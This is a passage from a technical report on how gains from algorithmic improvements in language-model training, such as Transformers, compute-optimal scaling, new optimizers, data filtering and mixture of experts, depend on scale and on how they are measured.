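$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

They first put in the model size and data that Kaplan's rule recommends for a budget $C$, which are $N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}$ and $D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$. The reducible loss under Kaplan's rule is then

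$$R(C) = \frac{28738}{C^{0.2482}} + \frac{20.34}{C^{0.0756}}$$

With the best split, a reducible loss of $R$ takes only $5.4 \times 10^{19} / R^{6.51}$ FLOP. Dividing the budget $C$ by that amount gives the gain from correcting the split:

$$M(C) = \frac{C \, R(C)^{6.51}}{5.4 \times 10^{19}}$$

At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens, less than one token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend about 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens for nearly the same budget. Under Kaplan's rule, the first term of $R(C)$, the loss due to limited model size, is 0.09, and the second, the loss due to limited data, is 0.43. The best split would reach the same total of these two terms with about $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so the gain is a factor of 3.7.

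The gain grows because, under Kaplan's rule, each tenfold increase in compute makes the model more oversized for its data, so the data term comes to dominate the reducible loss. That term falls only as $C^{-0.076}$, while reducible loss under the best split falls as about $C^{-0.154}$. Near $10^{19}$ FLOP the two rules nearly agree, and the formula gives a gain of almost exactly 1. At very large budgets, the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute.

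The constants in the loss equation matter a good deal. Pearce and Song also list constants from a later re-analysis of the Chinchilla data, which set out to correct minor errors in the original fit. Repeating the calculation with those gives smaller gains:

| Budget (FLOP) | Parameters under Kaplan's rule | Tokens under Kaplan's rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
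| $10^{20}$ | 1.4 billion | 12 billion | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 50 billion | 43 billion | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| $10^{23}$ | 220 billion | 75 billion | 7.3 | 3.9 |

The corrected constants are probably better. They imply that the best model size grows as $C^{0.51}$, close to the 0.50 and 0.49 that Hoffmann and colleagues got from their other two methods, whereas the original constants imply 0.46. (The appendix also offers a simpler power law for large budgets, but it gives only 3.0 at $10^{23}$ FLOP, well below the full formula.)

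With the corrected constants, the total of 3,360 would stay roughly the same. Gundlach and colleagues measured the curve of the Retro Transformer, which has close to the best split, and calculated how much worse it would have done under Kaplan's rule. They never trained a model with Kaplan's split. As the gain from the correction falls from 3.7 to about 2.4, the gain from the original switch to Transformers therefore rises from 352 to about 550. The two gains also come from scaling laws with different slopes. The Transformer's exponent is 0.089 in the experiments and about 0.154 in the loss equation, so the same improvement in loss corresponds to different amounts of compute in each.

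$M(C)$ also overstates how much developers at the time gained from the correction, because they never followed Kaplan's rule exactly. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, a split much more lopsided toward parameters than GPT-3's. With GPT-3's actual size and data, the original loss equation gives a gain of about 3 from correcting the split, compared with 11 if the model had followed the rule. For Gopher the gain is about 4 instead of 13. With the corrected constants, the gains for the actual models are only about 1.6 for GPT-3 and 2 for Gopher.

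The gain from correcting the error grew with compute, which helps explain why the error lasted two years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests that the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it took an expensive set of large runs. The formula is consistent with this explanation. Below $10^{21}$ FLOP the gain is less than 2, and around $10^{19}$ FLOP an experiment comparing the two rules would have found nothing to fix.

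### How far the LSTM curve can be trusted

The evidence that the gain from the 2022 correction grows with compute is fairly strong. The loss equation is based on hundreds of models, and direct comparisons at two large budgets support the same conclusion, though the size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of about two. The evidence for the Transformer's much larger gain over the LSTM is weaker because it depends on the slope of one curve fitted to small models.

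Gundlach and colleagues tested this by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the Modern Transformer's by 25%, which moves the LSTM's exponent from 0.067 to about 0.060 or 0.073. They kept the LSTM's loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP at its measured value and changed only the slope of the line through that point. The total gain then ranges from 485 to 35,860.

They also tried changing the exponent but not the coefficient $A$, which gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million. They point out that this wider range overstates the uncertainty, because changing the exponent alone also changes the predicted losses inside the experiment, where the data already rule out large errors. The first range is the better measure, and it still spans a factor of 74.

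The share of the two scale-dependent changes is much steadier, because logarithms compress the uncertainty and the other innovations are small in every case. If those innovations stay at 2.6, the share is about 85% at the low end of the range and 91% at the high end.

An error of 25% in the gap is quite plausible. The reported statistical error on the LSTM's exponent is only 0.001, but that measures how well a line fits these particular runs, not whether all the large LSTMs were badly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues agree that tuning, the irreducible loss and the data are probably larger sources of error than the fit. The irreducible loss seems the least worrying of these. When they fitted it separately for each family, it was close to 1.9 every time, and assuming other values between 1.6 and 2.2 changed the total much less than changing the slope did. Still, the LSTMs' losses stop near 4.8,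 so they give little evidence of where an LSTM would level off, and if that is above 2.7, the gain has no finite value.

Tuning is a bigger concern. Kaplan and colleagues' mistake came partly from settings that suited some model sizes better than others, and the same could have happened here. The learning-rate search stopped at a width of 256, but the LSTMs went up to 384, so the learning rates for the largest ones were extrapolated. The search also used short runs, which may favour different learning rates from full runs. If the larger LSTMs were tuned worse than the smaller ones, the LSTM curve is too shallow and the estimated gain is too big.

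Gundlach and colleagues reply that their Transformer exponent falls within the range that Porian and colleagues found, and that their LSTM results are in line with earlier work. The agreement on Transformers is reassuring, but it doesn't test the LSTM's slope, which is the uncertain one. They acknowledge that they found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope, and that the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers well. Researchers long believed that plain stochastic gradient descent, an older optimizer, was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until one group found settings that made it nearly as good. They argue that an equally thorough search on large LSTMs would cost too much.

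They did check two of their choices for the LSTM, using a single layer and leaving out dropout. A two-layer version did worse than the single-layer one at every size and had a shallower slope. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was common in older LSTM recipes, raised the loss of a small model from 5.9 to 6.5. So neither choice handicapped the LSTM at the sizes they tested. But the Transformers got deeper as they grew, while the LSTMs only got wider, and nobody would build a single-layer LSTM for a budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A deeper LSTM might well overtake the single-layer one somewhere between the tested sizes and that budget.

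The largest LSTM was also unusual because its vocabulary table held about 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters, leaving little more than a million for the recurrent layers that process the text. Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute of the whole network, so they avoided the counting error that Kaplan and colleagues made. But nearly all of that compute went into scoring the vocabulary. In a much larger LSTM, most of the compute would go into the recurrent layers, so there is no good reason to expect the same slope.

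The models read sequences of only 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, which probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction, in the LSTM's favor. When Kaplan and colleagues trained both designs on sequences of 1,024 tokens, LSTMs did as well as Transformers of the same size on the early tokens but fell behind on later ones, which the LSTM's fixed-size memory would explain. The Transformer's advantage on long documents could therefore be larger than these experiments suggest. On the other hand, the LSTM's training passed corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, which limited how well it could learn to use even the 128 tokens it had.

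Much of the gain of 352 depends on a modest difference in slope. The LSTM's exponent is 75% of the Retro Transformer's. If it were 85%, and the LSTM's curve still passed through its measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain would be only about 30. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten at 2023 budgets.

Training a well-tuned LSTM at a larger scale, with $10^{20}$ FLOP, could narrow this down a lot. At that budget, the top of the range that Chen and colleagues covered, the fitted line predicts an LSTM loss of about 3.7. The slope that gives the low total of 485 predicts 3.6, and the slope that gives 35,860 predicts 3.8.

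## Components, optimizers, data filtering and mixture of experts at different scales

While developers were adopting Transformers and correcting how they split compute between model size and training data, they also made many smaller changes, most of which researchers have tested only on small models. How well those tests predict the results of a large run depends on the kind of change. Adjustments inside the Transformer seem to keep roughly the gain measured in small experiments. Filtering the training data stops helping once compute is plentiful relative to data, while a mixture of experts saves more compute as training runs get larger. For the newest optimizers, careful studies have reached different conclusions about whether the gain shrinks at larger scales.

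### Changes inside the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, tried at least three learning rates, and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
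| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the signals inside the network to keep them at a similar size from layer to layer, and RMSNorm is a simpler form of it. Rotary encoding marks each word's position by rotating the vectors that represent it. SwiGLU is an activation function in which one part of the signal controls how much of another part gets through.

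Each of these changes gives less than a twofold gain, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of the separate gains. Published estimates for single components also vary. Those that Gundlach and colleagues list for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7. They expect its gain to depend on the length of the text, and their models read only 128 tokens at a time. For tokenizers, they found an estimate of 1.68, based on a study in which an inefficient tokenizer raised training costs by 68%. They left it out of their total because they considered it too uncertain and found few standardized historical comparisons.

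The optimizer is the only one of these components they scaled by itself. Transformers trained with SGD and with AdamW had nearly parallel loss curves, which suggests a constant gain, though the SGD runs were unstable and their curve bent early on. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with SGD at a batch size above 128 sequences, or about 16,000 tokens, while large language models usually train on batches of millions of tokens. AdamW's practical advantage in a large run is therefore probably bigger than 1.67, even if the gain at a fixed small batch is constant.

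The evidence that the other components give constant gains is indirect. The Retro and Modern Transformers differ in four components at once, and their curves are nearly parallel, from which Gundlach and colleagues infer that no single component changes the exponent much. But one component's growing gain could cancel another's shrinking gain, and the combined comparison would show neither change. Constant gains are still the simplest explanation. A compute ratio also leaves out the added stability that better normalization and schedules give training, which matters most when a failed run is expensive.

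### Optimizers that beat AdamW

AdamW adjusts each weight separately. It uses the gradient, which measures how the loss changes with that weight, and scales each step according to the size of the weight's recent gradients. Several newer optimizers, including Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, treat a whole matrix of weights as a unit. Muon, for example, rebalances each update so that it is about equally strong in every direction instead of being dominated by a few.

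Developers of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, traced much of the claimed speedup to badly tuned baselines. Many papers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

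They then compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of data. For models up to 520 million parameters, they tuned each optimizer's settings one at a time until nothing improved. For the largest model, they extrapolated the best settings from the smaller ones. To calculate a speed-up, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against data at each model size and read off how many tokens AdamW would need to match the other optimizer's loss. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew. Scaling laws fitted to 16 runs predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla amount of data.

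Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, repeated the comparison on a similar set of models and found no fading:

| Parameters | Muon's speed-up, Wen and colleagues | Muon's speed-up, Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 billion | 1.3 to 1.4 | about 1.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 billion | about 1.3 | about 1.4 |
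| 1.2 to 1.4 billion | about 1.1 | about 1.4 |
| 7 billion (predicted) | slightly below 1 | no prediction |

Qiu and colleagues tuned each optimizer thoroughly only on the smallest model. For the larger ones, they derived rules for adjusting the learning rate to the network's width and depth. They also made weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, inversely proportional to width. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay constant, the speed-up quickly disappeared as models grew. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speed-up at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1, much like what Wen and colleagues reported at a similar size.

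The fading in the earlier study could therefore be at least partly due to poor settings. Wen and colleagues concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning at larger sizes, so they held its weight decay fixed. They checked their extrapolated settings with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters for AdamW but not for Muon. Qiu and colleagues checked all their optimizers on the larger models by doubling and halving the learning rate and weight decay, which never improved the loss. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, even a 2% difference in loss from poor settings is equivalent to about a 40% difference in compute.

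A smaller experiment shows how tuning can reverse the apparent trend. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compares Muon with adjusted and constant weight decay. Adjusting weight decay gave a gain of 1.52 when both schemes shared the same settings, but only 1.03 when both were tuned. As model size increased eightfold, the advantage in loss shrank from 0.035 to 0.024 bits per byte with shared settings, but grew from 0.0036 to 0.0051 with tuning. The models were tiny, with at most 15 million active parameters.

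Most other tests of Muon also suggest a roughly constant gain. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports nearly identical exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a variant of Muon. At a loss of 2.635, the gain was 1.55 for Muon and 2.01 for the variant. Liu and colleagues, from the developers of the Kimi models, reported a steady twofold speed-up from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues question that figure because the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

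In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters each needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon to reach a loss of 3.2. Larger models generally need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so Muon would save a larger share of the tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) has the largest comparison, which uses two mixture-of-experts models. One has 3 billion active parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, and the other has 8 billion and was trained on 1 trillion. Each took about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and Muon matched or beat AdamW on both. This counts against the prediction that Muon falls behind at larger sizes, although that prediction was for models trained on far less data per active parameter. The evaluation used test scores, so it gives no compute-equivalent gain.

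Larger runs usually have both bigger models and more data, and the two may affect the gain differently. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of matrix-based optimizers shrank with model size but grew with the number of tokens per parameter. SOAP overtook Muon when they trained a 300-million-parameter model on 16 times the Chinchilla amount of data. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect of data against a weaker baseline, with loss falling more steeply with data under Muon than under SGD in a model with about 100 million parameters.

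An unmodified Muon recipe might also get worse at scale because Muon rebalances its updates by repeating a short approximate calculation a fixed number of times, and the approximation fails for directions in which the update is very weak. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that, across models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the strength of the weak directions fell only slowly with model size in most layers, but almost in inverse proportion to it in some late layers. At frontier scale, those late layers would need more repetitions or a better approximation. Either change would be minor, so a test of the unmodified recipe would understate what Muon can do.

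Pretraining loss may still be the wrong measure for comparing optimizers. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found that AdamW did better than Muon after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) once the model had seen enough pretraining data. Larger models reached that point at fewer tokens per parameter. When a model will be fine-tuned, Muon's advantage can therefore shrink and then reverse, even if its gain in pretraining loss stays the same.

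### Filtering the training data

Most web text is advertising, boilerplate, near-duplicates or garbled fragments, so developers usually discard most of it before training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether filtering still helps when compute is abundant and data are scarce.

They drew random samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models on each sample with and without filtering. The smallest sample had 670 million tokens and the largest 10 billion, and the models had from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They let training run through the same text many times, so that each dataset could show the best loss it allowed at any cost. On the smallest sample they tried five filters:

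| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Documents with common English words | 50.4% |
| Documents without excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| Documents in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and scores quality | 2.1% |

The unfiltered sample gave the worst loss with little compute but the best with enough compute, when a billion-parameter model reached 3.37. The test texts were a cleaned web collection, educational pages and synthetic documents, so training on unfiltered text eventually improved predictions of clean text.

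The model had to be large as well as trained for a long time. Models with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones, while models with 330 million or more did so after enough passes over the data. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can process bad text in components that don't interfere with what it learns from good text, and that a small network has no room for this. They support the idea with a simple mathematical model and with experiments on junk text. In one, they added documents with their words shuffled into random order, which still show which words occur together. These documents hurt the smallest model but, after long training, improved the one with 330 million parameters.

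Filtering therefore becomes harmful only when compute is large relative to the stock of text. A billion-parameter model began to do better when trained on unfiltered text than on RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, which takes about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. With the 10-billion-token sample, this took about ten passes, or $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. A 15-fold increase in data thus raised the compute at which filtering became harmful about 150-fold. A developer with more of both compute and text may therefore still benefit from filtering.

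For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project a crossing near $10^{30}$ FLOP. They put the largest current pretraining runs near $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about 1/2,000 of that, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. Two ways of fitting the projection agree closely, but both extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to an archive 24,000 times as large. The experiments also covered only dense Transformers, which have no experts, and no training after pretraining.

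The result is compatible with the usual finding that filtering helps. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models of several sizes, each trained on 172 billion tokens, did better on eight tasks with filtered text than with a random selection from the same web datasets. Filtering therefore improved the text without reducing how much of it the models saw. The projection implies that filtering should still help today's largest runs on web text. Forethought cites the data-filtering study as evidence that some gains reverse with more compute. This is correct for a fixed stock of data but easy to misread as a claim about current frontier models.

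### How much a mixture of experts saves

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixtures of experts, because the router and the balancing of work between experts are hard to study in very small models. They used earlier publications to estimate a gain of at most 2x, which they treated as constant across scales. They acknowledge that gains from newer methods of scaling the number of experts might depend on scale, but these methods fall outside the period they study.

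Two larger investigations found much bigger gains that grow with compute. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran over 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, most of them inactive on any one token. They varied the number of training tokens and what they call granularity, which is how finely the model divides its experts. Standard designs made each expert as large as the block it replaced. Splitting each expert into several smaller ones, and sending each token to proportionally more of them, lets the router choose a more precise combination at nearly the same cost. The loss followed

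$$L = c + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{a + g\,G^{-\gamma}}{N^{\alpha}}$$

where $N$ is now the total number of parameters, $D$ the number of tokens and $G$ the granularity, and the other letters are fitted constants. They used this law to find the best design for each budget, including the cost of routing. At $10^{20}$ FLOP, the best mixture of experts matched a dense Transformer with 20 times the compute. Past $10^{25}$ FLOP the gain exceeded 40. By a rough count, their largest runs used a little under $10^{20}$ FLOP, so the figure of 20 is at the edge of the data and the figure of 40 depends on extending the law by five orders of magnitude.

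Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group. They first worked out how the best learning rate, batch size and split of compute change with budget, separately for dense models and mixtures of experts. The gain from using a mixture of experts instead of a dense model depended mainly on the compute budget and the share of experts active on each token. It grew with more compute and with a smaller active share. Their formula predicts a gain of just over 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP for a model with many small experts, 3.1% of them active.

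They tested the prediction by comparing a model that used 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters on each token with a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used about seven times as much compute. The final losses differed by only about 0.01, and the mixture of experts had a slightly higher average test score, 45.5 against 44.0. This is strong evidence for the size of the gain near $10^{22}$ FLOP, but the evidence that the gain grows with scale comes from the smaller runs, at $10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP.

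Much of the disagreement between 2 and 7 disappears when the formula is applied to different designs. Its published coefficients give these gains (with compute in logarithms to base 10 and granularity to base 2, which reproduces the paper's own figures):

| Design | Gain at $10^{20}$ FLOP | Gain at $10^{22}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of experts active, large experts (granularity 2) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
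| 3.1% of experts active, small experts (granularity 12) | 4.6 | 7.2 |

A gain of 2 is therefore a fair figure for a mixture with a few large experts. That gain grows by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, so it would look almost constant over a narrow range of budgets. The sparser design's gain grows by about 26% over the same increase. The gain from mixture of experts thus depends on the design even at a fixed budget, and developers who moved to sparser designs as their budgets grew got more than either row alone implies.

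The difference between 7 and 20 is harder to settle. Tian and colleagues point out that Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser base model, with 1 in 64 experts active compared with 1 in 32 in their own, and kept the same training settings in every experiment. Sparser designs do have bigger gains, so some of the difference may be real. The uniform settings are more worrying because they could have suited one design better than the other. The lower estimate seems more reliable for a carefully tuned comparison, since Tian and colleagues tuned the two designs separately and ran a direct test at larger scale.

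Neither estimate fits Clark and colleagues' 2022 conclusion that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones shrinks with size and eventually disappears. But they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, and the best ratio of data to parameters differs between the two designs. A compute-equivalent gain should compare the least compute each design needs to reach a given loss. According to the fits by Tian and colleagues, the best mixture of experts at $10^{20}$ FLOP uses about 35% less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.5 times as many tokens. At $10^{22}$ FLOP, it uses 44% less per token and trains on 1.8 times as many.

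If experimenters give both designs the ratio of data to model size that suits the dense one, the mixture of experts gets too little data, which raises its loss and understates its gain. The mismatch grows with the budget, so it also hides some of the gain's growth. Small departures from the best ratio waste little compute. If a mixture of experts followed the Chinchilla loss equation, using the dense model's split at $10^{22}$ FLOP would waste only about a tenth of its compute. Training every model on the same fixed dataset can distort the comparison far more, because each larger model is further from its best ratio.

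Krajewski and colleagues give the same explanation for the 2022 result and add that dense models outperform mixtures of experts when both have far too little data. However, their fitted constants don't predict this at 130 billion tokens. As the models grow without limit, the loss levels off at about 1.19 for the mixture of experts and at a worse 1.51 for the dense Transformer. Too little data can explain why the earlier comparison understated the gain from mixture of experts, but the predicted reversal probably had other causes too, such as settings that suited the dense models better.

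How long the growth continues is also uncertain. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which adding experts mostly changes the constants in a scaling law rather than the exponents, as Liu and Gore also expect. Under those conditions, a gain could grow over the tested range and level off later. Part of the growth in the estimate by Krajewski and colleagues comes from redesigning the model as compute increases, since the best granularity rises from 8 near $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP to 64 above $10^{24}$. All these figures count only arithmetic operations and leave out the extra memory for inactive experts and the overhead of moving data between chips, which can offset some of the saving in practice.

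### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, developers now train models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Forethought says this method probably produced the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Ho and Berg, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth ten times the pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

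A better base model gets more out of the same amount of reinforcement learning because it succeeds more often at the start. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 15% of problems produce at least one right answer to learn from. If the chance is 0.01%, only about one problem in 600 does, and almost all the compute goes into attempts that produce no success to reinforce. Easier problems can help a weak model get started, but according to Forethought, several papers report that small models level off at far lower performance than larger, longer-trained ones. They also report that without enough scale, reinforcement learning doesn't teach the range of behaviours that hard problems require.

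This makes a growing gain likely but doesn't measure it, and measuring it would be difficult for several reasons. The result of a run no longer depends only on total compute, but also on how the developer divides it between pretraining and reinforcement learning. A gain function would have to specify both budgets or use the best division at every scale. Reinforcement learning also comes last, after choices about data, pretraining and an intermediate stage of training, so researchers would have to settle all of those before running an experiment that varied only scale. If pretraining alone can't reach the target score at any budget, the gain at that score has no finite value.

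There is also no agreed measure of performance. Pretraining loss doesn't capture the benefit, and scores on problems like those in training may miss the most important gains. Forethought argues that the method probably matters because it improves performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and knows of no clear public measure of that improvement. It considers strong scale dependence rather likely but finds no conclusive evidence for it. A developer could still compare fixed recipes on a fixed set of hard problems at several model sizes. The measured gain would apply to those problems and recipes, but might be a poor guide to gains on other kinds of task.

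## Why a single insight has no single size

The problems with measuring gains in reinforcement learning also affect the best-studied changes, such as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, though less severely. Measuring the size of that insight requires choosing a scale, an older algorithm for comparison, a way to divide credit among changes made together, and a measure of performance. Different reasonable choices can give answers that differ by a factor of hundreds.

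### Which budget stays fixed

The curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small models show how much the choice of budget matters. With compute $C_T$, the Modern Transformer has a reducible loss of $86.2\,C_T^{-0.093}$. With compute $C_L$, the LSTM has a reducible loss of $39.7\,C_L^{-0.067}$. Setting the two equal and solving for each budget in turn gives

$$C_T \approx 4{,}200\;C_L^{0.720} \qquad\qquad C_L \approx 9.4 \times 10^{-6}\;C_T^{1.388}$$

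The gain is the ratio $C_L/C_T$. Its value depends on which of the two budgets the calculation starts from:

| Fixed budget | Loss to match | Compute the other design needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, $10^{16}$ FLOP | 5.26 | $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ | 7 |
| Transformer, $10^{16}$ FLOP | 4.70 | $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ | 15 |
| LSTM, $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 3.21 | $3.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 365 |
| Transformer, $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP | 2.66 | $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ | 3,600 |

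At the 2023 budget of $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the two answers differ tenfold. A Transformer could have matched the loss of an LSTM trained on that budget with 1/365 of the compute, but an LSTM would have needed 3,600 times the budget to match a Transformer trained on it. The second figure is larger because the Transformer reaches a lower loss, where the gap between the curves is wider. In general, the gain measured at the newer design's budget equals the gain measured at the older design's budget raised to the ratio of the curves' exponents, here 1.39. The difference between the two answers therefore increases with the gain, and they agree at every budget only if the curves are parallel.

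These figures are all calculated from rounded fits. At a loss of 5.3, the rounded numbers give a gain of 6.8, where Gundlach and colleagues report 7.9. Rounding in the LSTM's exponent alone could change the 3,600 by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Only the gain of 7 lies within the range of their experiments. The 365 is close to the 352 they give for the original switch to Transformers only by coincidence, because they calculated the 352 for a fixed Transformer budget, assuming older components and Kaplan's split of compute.

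Gundlach and colleagues use the older algorithm's budget to define the gain function but the newer one's for their total for 2023, so anyone comparing figures needs to check which budget applies. Specifying a target loss fixes both budgets, but the gain then depends on the target.

The ambiguity is smaller when the algorithms are closer together. Davidson (2026) gives an example with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A company trains this year's model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and last year's methods would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match it, a 3.3-fold gain. If the company scales the new methods down to last year's budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP, last year's methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match them, a 2.5-fold gain.

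### The older algorithm in the comparison

Suppose a developer trains a new mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, always with the same methods and each time with 4.1 times as much compute, which is about how fast the budgets of notable models have grown. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, measured against LSTMs, the gain of these models grows by about 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers it doesn't grow at all, if a mixture of experts always saves a factor of two. After six years, one comparison gives a 19-fold improvement in algorithms and the other gives none. (The rounded fits for the Modern Transformer give 48% a year with the LSTM's budget fixed and 73% with the Transformer's, so the choice of budget matters here too.)

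The result changes again if the reference is a Transformer that follows Kaplan's rule for splitting compute. By the formula for $M(C)$, the gain from correcting the split is about 2.6 at $10^{16}$ FLOP, where the rule makes models too small, and about 1 at $10^{19}$. The developer's algorithms would seem to get worse over that range and then improve, by about 37% a year near $10^{21}$ FLOP, 55% near $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ and 77% near $10^{24}$. A forecaster who saw only these rates might conclude that research was speeding up, even though by assumption nobody has discovered anything.

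The 0% figure is probably too low. According to the formula that Tian and colleagues fitted, the gain from a sparse mixture of experts over dense Transformers grows by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. Budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, so the gain grows by about 15% a year, again without any change of method.

Gundlach and colleagues stress that this is a measurement problem, separate from whether progress will continue. Someone could be certain that next year's models will show a larger gain over LSTMs and still have no reason to expect any improvement on today's methods.

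Engineering work can produce the same confusion. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a developer whose chips run at 60% of peak speed. The developer buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then get it back to 60%. That is a 1.5-fold gain over the week before the fix, but efficiency is the same as it was a year earlier, when the developer had fewer chips. Forecasters who multiply the 1.5 by the full growth in chips count the same improvement twice.

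### Splitting a gain among its parts

New methods usually combine several changes, and their combined gain needn't equal the product of the individual gains. Four components separate the Modern Transformer from the Retro Transformer. Multiplying the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for each one separately predicts a combined gain of 3.55, but the fitted curves give only 1.33. For the full set of changes from the LSTM to the Modern Transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7 and the fitted curves give 7.9. Nearly all of this larger discrepancy comes from the same four components, so it isn't independent evidence.

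They explain this with an analogy to cars. A Ford Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than it did in the original, because nothing around it fits. Judging the modern engine by this swap would give it too much credit, and the same would happen with the gearbox or the brakes. Similarly, one old component may do more harm in a modern Transformer than it did among the old components it was chosen to work with.

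Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Say that components A and B both have an old and a new version, and that efficiency relative to the old pair is as follows:

| | Old B | New B |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 1 | 0.9 |
| New A | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Taking the new A out of the new pair lowers efficiency from 1.3 to 0.9, so A seems to be worth a factor of 1.44. By the same test B is worth 1.63, and the product is 2.35, although the whole package is worth only 1.3. But adding the new A to the old pair lowers efficiency by a fifth, so whether A helps depends on whether the new B is already in place. Averaging each change's effect over the two orders gives about 1.07 for A and 1.21 for B. These multiply to 1.3, but the average is a convention for dividing up the gain and doesn't predict what either change would do in a particular system.

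The choice of optimizer is one example. Adam clearly helps Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or RMSProp. A researcher measuring the gain from Adam would therefore have got different results in 2016 and 2020.

The shortfall is less certain than the gap between 3.55 and 1.33 makes it look. When Gundlach and colleagues compare individual training curves instead of fitted scaling curves, the four components together give a gain of 2.7. This is arguably the fairer comparison, since the separate gains also come from single small models. On this evidence the components still overlap, but on a log scale their combined gain is about three-quarters of the predicted gain, compared with less than a quarter on the fitted curves.

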